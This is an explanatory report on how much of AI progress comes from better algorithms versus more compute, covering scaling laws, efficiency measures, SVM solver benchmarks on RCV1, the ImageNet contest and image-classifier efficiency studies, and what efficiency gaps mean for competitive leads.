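# Algorithms and compute in AI progress: how much each contributes, and what efficiency gaps mean for competition

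## What algorithmic efficiency means and how its share is calculated

AI systems have improved since 2012 because developers have used far more computation to build them and have found methods and data that produce a better system from each unit of computation. The second source of improvement is called algorithmic progress. Computer scientists have long measured it for problems such as sorting and linear programming. For neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, most systematic measurements date from 2020 or later.

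How much of AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute matters for competition between companies and between countries. Compute costs money and requires chips, which a government can withhold. A better algorithm may reach every rival through a published paper, or one company may keep it secret.

### Training, compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into short pieces (tokens), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the average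 negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 4.0 means about as much uncertainty as a blind choice among 55 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.0 about as much as a choice among 20.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard language model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, it is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The count normally covers only the run that produced the finished model. It excludes the compute later used to run the model (inference compute) and the compute used for experiments, which is substantial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research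 compute in 2024.

Loss falls with size, data and compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents α and β are well below one, so each further cut in loss requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount, which would soon stop helping. This is why nearly every figure in the subject is a factor, such as "three times a year", and why logarithms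 are so common.

A better method shifts the whole curve, so the same loss takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. The gain is scale-invariant if f has the same value for small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if the value changes with compute, usually growing with it.

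Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. It is the amount of compute the run would have needed with the reference method. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image classifiers became 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called the estimate speculative because it applies an efficiency gain from one task to the largest systems in every field.

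### What may count as algorithmic

In its narrowest sense, "algorithm" covers the design of the network (its architecture) and the procedure that trains it. Gundlach and colleagues include activation functions, normalisation, the optimiser and its step-size schedule, and the rule for dividing a compute budget between more parameters and more data. This last is a planning rule rather than an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it changes how well a model performs for a given amount of compute.

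Gains from data are harder to classify. When a newer model matches an older model's loss with fewer tokens, either the text was better or the method learned more from it. Ho and colleagues say their statistical model cannot separate the two, so their figures for algorithmic progress include gains from better data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" and suspects that most of it comes from data. In a February 2026 essay, it compares two language models released almost six years apart, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. At tenfold progress a year, they should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs look too similar to account for that. The training text did change a great deal, from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly machine-written material. Epoch AI concedes, however, that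 some studies still found very fast progress after trying to leave out models trained on synthetic text or by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). The distinction matters to competitors because they can read about an architecture but have to buy or rebuild a dataset.

Developers also improve models after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. They train the model on instructions and worked solutions, connect it to tools, or have it produce several answers and pick one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such enhancements into compute-equivalent gains. They found that most of those they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, while the extra fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much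 as the original training. Because these gains are specific to particular tasks, the factors can't be multiplied into one general figure. Learning to use a web browser, for example, makes a model much better at some benchmarks and no better at others. Ho and colleagues leave out all gains made after pretraining.

Counting operations misses two ways to reduce the dollar cost of training. Hernandez and Brown note that their measure excludes gains from using lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier.

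Researchers seldom observe algorithmic progress directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and call the remainder algorithmic. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The algorithmic remainder also includes any measurement errors, such as those caused by unreported compute.

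### Two ways to calculate a share

The simpler calculation compares growth in the two inputs, algorithmic efficiency and compute. Gundlach and colleagues summarise Ho and colleagues as finding that, for language models, algorithmic efficiency grew by more than four orders of magnitude over about ten years, while compute grew by seven. In round numbers, these gains are 10⁴ and 10⁷, which multiply to 10¹¹. Because the logarithms add, algorithms account for 4 of the 11 orders of magnitude, or 36%, and compute for the other 64%. Counting doublings gives the same result, since 10⁴ is about 13 doublings and 10⁷ about 23.

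Small changes in the inputs can change the algorithmic share considerably. Ho and colleagues compare a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms since 2014 with a roughly millionfold rise in compute, which gives algorithms a 42% share. Changing what counts as "algorithmic" changes it even more. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a common estimate for pretraining alone, algorithms account for ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth with later training included is tenfold a year, which raises the share to ln 10 / ln 50, or 59%, at the same rate of compute growth. The two estimates also differ in ways besides scope (the threefold figure is based on models up to 2023, and Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2 to 50), but anyone quoting a share should say which estimate they used.

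The logarithmic share measures resources, not what they achieved. Dividing up an improvement in performance requires working out how much each cause changed the loss, but *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that the credit depends on the order in which the causes are added. In an invented example, a model starts at a loss of 4.0. More compute with the old algorithms lowers the loss to 3.2, better algorithms with the old compute lower it to 3.7, and both together lower it to 3.0.

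| Order | Drop credited to compute | Drop credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7 | 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The Shapley share, from cooperative game theory, is a cause's average contribution over all the orders in which the causes can be added. Compute gets 75% of the total drop of 1.0, and algorithms get 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same method to separate algorithms, compute and data, averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes.

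Compute alone would have cut the loss by 0.8 and better algorithms alone by 0.3, which adds up to 1.1, but together they cut it by 1.0. The Shapley method's averaging subtracts half of this 0.1 overlap from each cause, which gives algorithms a 25% share. This is a defensible convention because it treats the causes symmetrically and the shares always sum to the whole. Without the better algorithms, however, progress in the example would have been 20% smaller, not 25%, because compute alone achieves 0.8 of the 1.0.

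The Shapley share and the logarithmic share can differ for the same history. They are equal in one special case, where the removable part of the loss is a power of effective compute, the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, and the analyst divides up the logarithm of the removable loss. The order in which the improvements are counted then makes no difference. Real data rarely fit this case, and a Shapley share also depends on which two models the analyst compares.

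### From a gap to a lead in time

Suppose one developer has G times the effective compute of a rival, and the rival's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years the rival has grown by gᵗ, and it reaches the leader's present position when gᵗ = G. Taking logarithms,

t = ln G / ln g

Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and they give threefold a year as a standard estimate for pretraining efficiency gains. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives g = 15, so a tenfold gap is worth ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies gains from hardware, investment and algorithms to get a deliberately cautious growth rate of tenfold a year, which would make the same gap worth exactly one year. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap, a hundredfold gap at g = 15 is worth about 20 months,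 only twice as much as a tenfold one.

The formula assumes that the rival does not narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods. A tenfold gap might consist of five times the compute and methods twice as efficient. If the rival learns the methods, a fivefold gap remains, and the lead shrinks from 10 months to 7. Epoch AI argues that when many actors can easily replicate an innovation, others soon catch up with the laboratory that made it.

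It also assumes that the gap is the same at every scale. An efficiency advantage measured on small models may be larger or smaller in the training runs that decide the competition.

The remaining assumption, that both sides grow at the same rate, is probably the one that fails most often. While it holds, the lead stays at 10 months. If the leader grows twentyfold a year and the rival fifteenfold, a tenfold gap widens to 13.3-fold after one year, and the lead becomes eleven and a half months. A rival that cannot get more chips and relies on efficiency gains of threefold a year needs about 25 months to close a tenfold gap. The growth rates in the formula are also historical averages across the field, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. The 10-month lead is therefore a rough estimate, and a firm's actual lead could easily be half or double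 that.

### Matching an old level and reaching a new one

Most measurements of algorithmic efficiency track how much less training compute is needed each year to match a level of performance that some system has already reached. This yearly reduction is called catch-up progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. When these rates compound over three years, a follower would need 1/27 of the original compute at the low end and 1/216,000 at the high end.

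None of these figures measures how much a new method helped the first system to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier they used as their baseline. No earlier system had matched its accuracy, so they had no older training run to compare it with, and their measurement leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved. They suspect that the omitted savings are large. They think that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more than that.

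The choice of target capability level also affects the result. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since the old models would have reached it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, almost all the credit goes to algorithms, because the old models might never have reached it, however much compute they used. On Hernandez and Brown's image data, the measured pace of progress can vary about tenfold between an easy and a hard target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore measures both how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls and how fast capability rises at a fixed compute budget. The second measure is closer to what a frontier developer wants to know, though a fixed budget well below the frontier still leaves out the largest systems.

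Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the distinction into an economic model of AI research. He defines efficiency as research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability as the share of tasks it can do at all. He is modeling inference compute, so his numbers do not apply to training, but his reasoning does. In simpler models, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, a developer that can train last year's best model with a tenth of the compute may still be unable to train next year's.

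## Support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent

A support vector machine (SVM) is a model that is fitted to data by minimising a particular formula. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a procedure for doing the fitting, and it can train an SVM as readily as a neural network, so the two are not alternatives. A claim that SGD "beats" SVMs may mean that it trains the same SVM faster than older procedures, by a factor of up to about 16,000 in one well-known benchmark. It may also refer to the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a neural network trained by SGD beat image classifiers built on SVMs.

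### The model and two ways to train it

A linear SVM sorts items into two classes. To decide whether a news article belongs in a category, a program first turns the article into a list of numbers x, one for every word in the vocabulary, with high values for words that are frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. Most of the numbers are zero. The SVM has a list of weights w, one per word. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score ⟨w, x⟩. It puts the article in the category if the score is positive and leaves it out if the score is negative.

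Training means finding the w that minimises

f(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max{0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩}

Here n is the number of training articles, and yᵢ is +1 if article i belongs to the category and −1 if it does not. The first term penalises large weights, which keeps the margin between the two classes wide, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the hinge loss, is zero for an article that the classifier gets right by a sufficient amount, and it grows as the score falls further short of that amount. The function is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so every solver that runs for long enough ends up with essentially the same classifier, and the solvers differ only in how long they take.

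SGD starts with all weights at zero. At step t it picks one article at random and makes one of two updates:

- if yₜ⟨w, xₜ⟩ < 1, then w ← (1 − ηₜλ)w + ηₜyₜxₜ
- otherwise, w ← (1 − ηₜλ)w

At every step, SGD shrinks all the weights slightly. If the article was on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, SGD also moves the weights of the words in it towards the right answer. The step size ηₜ falls over time, typically as 1/(λt), so that later articles don't undo what was learned from earlier ones. An ordinary ("batch") gradient method averages the corrections from all n articles before each change to w.

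The older solver SVMLight, which Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University wrote in the late 1990s, instead works on an equivalent problem with one unknown per training article. Each unknown measures how much its article counts in the final classifier. SVMLight adjusts a few unknowns at a time, choosing those furthest from their proper values. To find them, it keeps a running figure for every article, which it updates after each adjustment by comparing the articles whose unknowns changed with all the others. A larger training set therefore makes each adjustment slower, and it also requires more adjustments. Joachims (2006) found in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time* that SVMLight's running time grew roughly as n^1.7, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times the data took about fifty times as long.

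SVMPerf, Joachims's replacement for SVMLight, makes one pass through the data per round, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set. Its training time grew roughly as n^0.8, where n is the number of training articles. An SGD step takes the same time however many articles there are, because it uses only one.

Much of SVMLight's bookkeeping is unnecessary for a linear classifier. *A Dual Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale Linear SVM* (Hsieh, Chang and colleagues, 2008) points out that the list w already sums up what all the articles contribute, so a program that keeps w in memory can adjust one article's unknown without consulting the rest. Comparing articles with one another is worthwhile only in non-linear SVMs, where no such short summary exists. SVMLight, the slowest program in the benchmark, was therefore a general tool used on a problem that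 allowed a large shortcut.

### The RCV1 benchmark

Léon Bottou's *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)* (2011) compared solvers on RCV1, an archive of Reuters news stories. The task was to recognise stories in the CCAT category, which covers corporate and industrial news. The training set had 781,265 documents with 47,152 features, and the test set had 23,149 documents. All the solvers minimised the hinge-loss objective with λ = 10⁻⁴.

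| Solver | Training time | Test error | Time as a multiple of one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMLight | about 16,000 s | 6.02% | 16,000 |
| SVMPerf | about 45 s | 6.03% | 45 |
| LibLinear | 2.5 s | 6.02% | 2.5 |
| SGD | under 1 s | 6.02% | under 1 |

The last column slightly understates SGD's advantage because SGD finished in less than a second. The first two times are extrapolations from a machine that was 30% slower. In *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet reported times on that machine of 23,642 seconds for SVMLight, 66 for SVMPerf and 1.4 for SGD. SGD was therefore about 16,900 times as fast as SVMLight and 47 times as fast as SVMPerf.

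SGD was 16,000 times faster than SVMLight, 45 times faster than SVMPerf, and at least 2.5 times faster than LibLinear. Much of the largest factor reflects gains that the other two solvers also achieved, since SVMPerf was about 356 times faster than SVMLight, and LibLinear was 18 times faster than SVMPerf. On the logarithmic scale usually used for such gains, SVMPerf accounts for 61% of the total and SGD's margin over LibLinear for only 9%. These steps rank the programs by speed, not by publication date; LibLinear's solver was published after SGD's.

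Even between the same two methods, the measured speedup varies a good deal with the settings. SGD was 47 times faster than SVMPerf in Bottou and Bousquet's test. In *Pegasos*, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues used the same category and the same λ, and stopped each program at the same accuracy on the training objective. Their own version of SGD, also called Pegasos, took 0.16 seconds against 3.6 for SVMPerf, a factor of about 22. Hsieh and colleagues then ran Pegasos on RCV1 and found it only 3.3 times faster than SVMPerf, at 21.9 seconds against 72. Their own method, the one in LibLinear, took 2.6 seconds, making it about eight times faster than Pegasos.

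The reversal is most likely due to the difference in λ. Hsieh and colleagues' settings correspond to a λ of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 70 times smaller than Bottou's, and the running time of Pegasos rises in proportion to 1/λ. LibLinear's solver is a close relative of SGD. Like SGD, it visits one article at a time and adds a multiple of that article to w, but it computes the best step size for each article, while Pegasos follows a preset schedule. Hsieh and colleagues did not time Bottou's program, so their result does not directly contradict his table. They noted that his code used single-precision arithmetic, which saves time independently of the algorithm.

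SGD's advantage was smaller in Bottou's other results. When he trained classifiers with the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the hinge loss, and a much smaller λ, the errors were lower, at 5.13 to 5.14%, and SGD was four to eight times as fast as LibLinear's two solvers. On Alpha, a dataset with only 500 features, plain SGD took 51 seconds, while LibLinear's faster solver took 19 and had a marginally lower error. A variant of SGD that averages the weights over many steps took 4 seconds.

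The factor also depends on the size of the training set. If SVMLight's time grows as n^1.7, it would have taken about 320 seconds on a tenth of the RCV1 documents, and SGD's advantage would have been a few hundredfold. With ten times the documents, SVMLight would have needed more than nine days. The gain is therefore scale-dependent in the sense defined earlier, although here the scale is the amount of data.

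### Why a rough answer is good enough

SGD is a bad algorithm by the usual standards of numerical optimisation. Let ρ be the distance between the objective and its minimum. Batch gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), so cutting ρ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ only doubles the number of steps. For SGD the number is proportional to 1/ρ, so the same cut multiplies it by a hundred. Bottou's *Large Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* calls SGD's speed as an optimiser "catastrophic".

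Bottou and Bousquet explain why this hardly matters. They split a classifier's error, beyond what is unavoidable, into three parts:

E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

The approximation error E_app arises because the model may not be able to represent the best possible rule. A linear classifier, for instance, cannot express a rule that depends on combinations of words. The estimation error E_est arises because the training set is only a sample, so the weights that fit it best are not quite the best for new articles. The optimisation error E_opt arises because the solver stops before reaching the minimum.

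When data are scarce and time is plentiful, it makes sense to optimise until E_opt is negligible, and the choice of solver does not affect the result. When time is the constraint, it is better to process more examples, which reduces E_est, than to drive E_opt far below E_est. The extra optimisation fits the weights more exactly to a sample that only approximates the underlying distribution.

Their experiments support this. A sophisticated solver called TRON found the minimum to ten digits of accuracy in less than a minute, which SGD could not do at all. But the loss on the test documents had stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD. When limited to one second, a batch method called conjugate gradients did much better with a random 30,000 documents than with the whole training set. SGD on the whole set reached the same test performance even sooner.

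Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee for SVMs. After T steps, Pegasos is within about 1/(λT) of the minimum, leaving aside constants and logarithms. To come within ε, it therefore needs about 1/(λε) steps. Each step handles only the d non-zero features of one article, so the running time is of order

d/(λε)

The formula does not include n, the number of training articles. In the RCV1 test, λ was 10⁻⁴ and ε was 0.00589, which gives about 1.7 million steps, or slightly more than two passes through the training set. An average article had about 76 non-zero features, so training took about 130 million multiplications. The time of 0.16 seconds is about what one would expect from a desktop processor. If the archive had been ten times larger, the same number of steps would have used at most about a fifth of it.

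Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, took this a step further and showed that training time can fall as the data grow. If the aim is a certain test error, extra data can never make the job harder in principle, since a developer can always ignore them. But they can make it easier. A larger sample reduces the estimation error, which leaves more of the permitted error for careless optimisation. In their analysis the time Pegasos needs is proportional to

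d / (ε/‖w₀‖ − c/√n)²

where w₀ is a good reference classifier, ε is how much worse than w₀ the result may be, and c is a constant. Suppose n₀ articles are just enough to reach the target with unlimited computing time. With 1.44 times n₀, the formula puts the time at 36 times its eventual minimum, and with four times n₀ it is only four times the minimum.

They observed the same pattern in practice. Near the lower limit, 10 to 20% more data cut the running time by a factor of about five. On a forest cover dataset, four times as much data cut it by a factor of ten. SVMLight, by contrast, took longer with more data. On RCV1, it reached a given error in 1,371 seconds (about 23 minutes) with 330,000 articles and in 4.4 hours with 700,000.

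With SGD, data can substitute for compute. A company with a large training set needs less compute than a rival with a small one to reach the same error, even if both run identical code. An efficiency comparison that doesn't hold the amount of data fixed won't account for this effect.

### Non-linear kernels

All of this applies to linear SVMs. Many problems need a curved boundary between the classes, which SVMs can produce using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. The score of a new example is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. No short list w summarises them, so an SGD step may have to compare the chosen example with every training example that has received a weight so far. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the running time becomes proportional to n/(λε), because the computation per step now depends on n, although the number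 of steps still does not.

In their tests with a common kernel, the Gaussian, the SGD solver Pegasos was slower than SVMLight on three of four datasets and slower than LASVM, another solver built for kernels, on all four. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Pegasos took 4,200 seconds, SVMLight 290 and LASVM 280. They had also made λ a thousand times larger than usual on MNIST and a second digit dataset, which should have helped Pegasos. Error rates on the digit tasks are around half a percent, and a rough solution is not good enough at that level. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro, whose own results were for linear SVMs, wrote that they would still like to see a kernel method that gets faster with more data.

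The solver that was 16,000 times slower on news stories was 14 times faster on handwritten digits, so an efficiency gain from a new algorithm can be enormous but limited to one kind of problem.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

In the harder ImageNet contest, entrants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train on, and each system could offer five guesses per test image. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported an error of 15.3% for AlexNet, their winning entry, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error was 16.4%.

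The best of the other entries used a two-stage design. First, a fixed procedure designed by people computed features from each image, such as statistics of local edges and textures. Then a linear classifier, often an SVM, learned from those features. The neural network learned both its features and its classifier from the photographs. It was trained with SGD, but SGD could also have trained the SVMs in the other entries, so the choice of optimiser does not explain the result. SGD, with the help of graphics chips, made it practical to train a network with 60 million parameters on that many images.

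The network's compute-equivalent gain over the SVM systems is finite only if those systems could have matched its performance with enough compute. On RCV1, slower solvers can always match faster ones this way, because they all minimise the same convex function. In the ImageNet contest, the SVM systems may not have been able to catch up. Extra compute can remove the optimisation error, and extra photographs can reduce the estimation error, but neither affects the approximation error of a linear classifier on a fixed set of features. If that error alone was above 16%, no amount of compute would have let the SVM systems match the network, and the gain has no finite value.

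Nobody can be certain that the neural network's efficiency gain over SVMs was infinite. The SVM systems could have used more features, or a Gaussian kernel, which can approximate any continuous function given enough examples. A very large SVM might eventually have matched the network. But kernel training slows down as the data grow, and the SVM might have needed far more labelled photographs than anyone had. The gain could therefore be finite but too large to be meaningful in practice.

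The answer changes with a less ambitious target, such as an error of 26.2%. Both approaches could reach that, so the ratio is finite and might not favour the network. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this problem with hard and easy targets.

### Published solvers and short leads

The 16,000-fold efficiency gain in text classification around 2007 did not by itself give anyone a lasting advantage, because the researchers who found it released their code. Joachims put SVMPerf online with his 2006 paper. Bottou released his SGD code in August 2007 and two months later gave it a licence that allows reuse. The Pegasos code was on the web by 2008, when Hsieh and colleagues published their solver and posted the source code of every program in their comparison. Each of these solvers was the fastest available for perhaps a year.

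Companies were involved throughout. Bottou worked at NEC Laboratories, one of the Pegasos inventors was at Google, and two of Hsieh's co-authors were at Yahoo. Researchers at Google and Yahoo published their work even though both companies had as much text to classify as anyone.

Keeping SGD secret would have given a firm an advantage, but a shrinking one. Suppose the firm needed 1,000 classifiers of RCV1's size and wanted to try ten values of λ for each. At Bottou's timings, these 10,000 runs take about five years of machine time with SVMLight, five days with SVMPerf, seven hours with LibLinear and less than three hours with SGD. In 2005, a firm that alone had SGD could have taken on projects that were impractical for its rivals. By late 2006 the rivals would have had SVMPerf, and SGD would have saved the firm a few days, falling to a few hours after 2008, when the rivals would also have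 had LibLinear.

The earlier formula for a lead in time, t = ln G / ln g, supports the same conclusion. If rivals could only wait for faster computers, and computers doubled in speed every two years, a 16,000-fold gap would last 28 years, a 45-fold gap 11 years and a 2.5-fold gap less than three. The value of a secret method therefore depends on the best public method, which the secret's owner doesn't control.

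The method would also have been hard to keep secret. Learning from one example at a time goes back to the perceptron of 1957, as Bottou notes in his slides, and the update fits on two lines. Bottou and the Pegasos group published fast SGD solvers for SVMs within months of each other. A firm that kept such a solver secret in 2007 would probably have lost its advantage within a year or two through rediscovery alone. Large training sets are harder to copy, and according to Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro's analysis, they become more useful once everyone has a solver that can use them.

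Secrecy could have mattered more for the ImageNet network than for a faster solver, because rivals with a slow solver can still reach the target by buying more machines or waiting. If their method cannot reach it, they have to find a new one. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published their method, along with the code that ran it on graphics chips.

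## Image recognition from 2012 to 2022

After AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers kept improving image classifiers on the same benchmark and publishing their methods. The first widely cited estimates of how fast modern AI algorithms improve therefore came from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to a decade of published results and estimated a halving time of nine months, though their data were consistent with anything from four to 25 months.

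### Retraining newer networks to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown first trained a version of AlexNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images. It ended with the right label among its five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. (The 2012 contest entry did better by averaging several networks.) For 15 newer networks, mostly using public code, they then counted the compute each one needed to match AlexNet:

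compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four epochs at 0.39 billion. It therefore needed about 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations in each, which multiply to a 44-fold saving. These networks held the record for a time:

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total saving |
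|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed far fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations. ShuffleNet saved more compute by reducing the number of operations in each pass. At this level of accuracy, ResNet-50 cut compute by a factor of only 2.2, and VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet, although its final accuracy was higher.

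Hernandez and Brown suggest several possible causes of the savings but did not isolate the cause of each. In earlier work, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, had cut the compute needed to reach a different accuracy target 14-fold. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy reduced compute by a factor of 2.1. They warn that multiplying such factors together may not give the combined saving.

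The 44-fold estimate is quite sensitive to training details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, or step size, made an even larger difference. AlexNet kept its original schedule, with a tenfold cut every 30 epochs. On a similar schedule, many newer networks reached the target at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown gave them a smoother schedule, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

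Other choices probably made the gain look smaller. Unlike AlexNet, the later models had not been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and the version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained started from better initial parameters than the original. A larger omission is AlexNet's own efficiency gain over earlier systems, since Hernandez and Brown suggest that a new capability may represent a gain of 100-fold or more. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post accompanying their paper, compares AI research to a two-stage cycle in chip-making, in which a new capability is expensive at first and refinements then make it cheap. The 44-fold figure covers only the second stage and leaves out development work, such as the automated search that helped design EfficientNet.

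### Whether the gain was general

Critics objected that the 44-fold gain was in one measure on one task. Fewer operations do not necessarily take less time on a real chip, and a technique that improves image classification may not help with other tasks.

Hernandez and Brown had some evidence from other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a 2014 system called Seq2Seq used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations in training. Three years later the Transformer, a new network design, matched its performance a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a 61-fold saving. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute over its full training run than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and matched it by step 390,000 of 700,000. This was about an eightfold saving in roughly a year.

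Efficiency improved fastest in Dota 2, a team video game. OpenAI retrained its champion-beating system, OpenAI Five, with a fifth of the compute two months later (three, according to OpenAI's post). Some of the saving came from not having to adapt to rule changes, which the game's publisher had made about every two weeks during the original system's ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown put Go and Dota 2 in a separate category because in each case one research group was refining its own system.

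These comparisons partly answer the objection by showing that efficiency also improved outside ImageNet, but they all come from tasks that attracted heavy investment and saw a lot of progress. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates only on such tasks and thought the gains might be small for some kinds of reasoning.

Critics are right that operation counts are a poor guide to cost, but the counts can also understate the savings. In DAWNBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over about four years. The rest of the saving came from better use of the chips, newer hardware and lower cloud prices.

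OpenAI planned to track efficiency records in vision and translation, and invited submissions to a repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020). As of January 2025, the repository had last been updated on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after it was created.

### A statistical model of 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy, estimated compute and training-set size of 124 networks, extending a dataset from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They took at most three networks from each paper and left out any that came from automated architecture search, a rule that excludes EfficientNet. Without the noise term, their model is

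P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁(year − 2012) + a₂ ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁(year − 2012) + b₂ ln(images)

P is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with its first guess. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are given as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because the model multiplies the two factors, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The coefficient a₁ measures how much better methods get at using compute each year, and b₁ does the same for data.

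The fitted values were a₀ = 0.889, a₁ = 0.159 and a₂ = 0.154 for compute, and b₀ = 1.783, b₁ = 0.019 and b₂ = 0.063 for data. For AlexNet, this gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual accuracy of about 63%. With the same compute and images but 2022 methods, the model predicts 81%.

Doubling the compute raises C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, while a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. Algorithmic progress therefore raised C as much as doubling the compute would in 0.107/0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

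The interval for b₁ runs from −0.036 to 0.089, which includes zero, so there is no clear sign that newer methods learned more from the same images. This is only weak evidence that data efficiency stood still, because more than half of the networks had trained on the same ImageNet pictures, leaving little variation in data from which to estimate a change.

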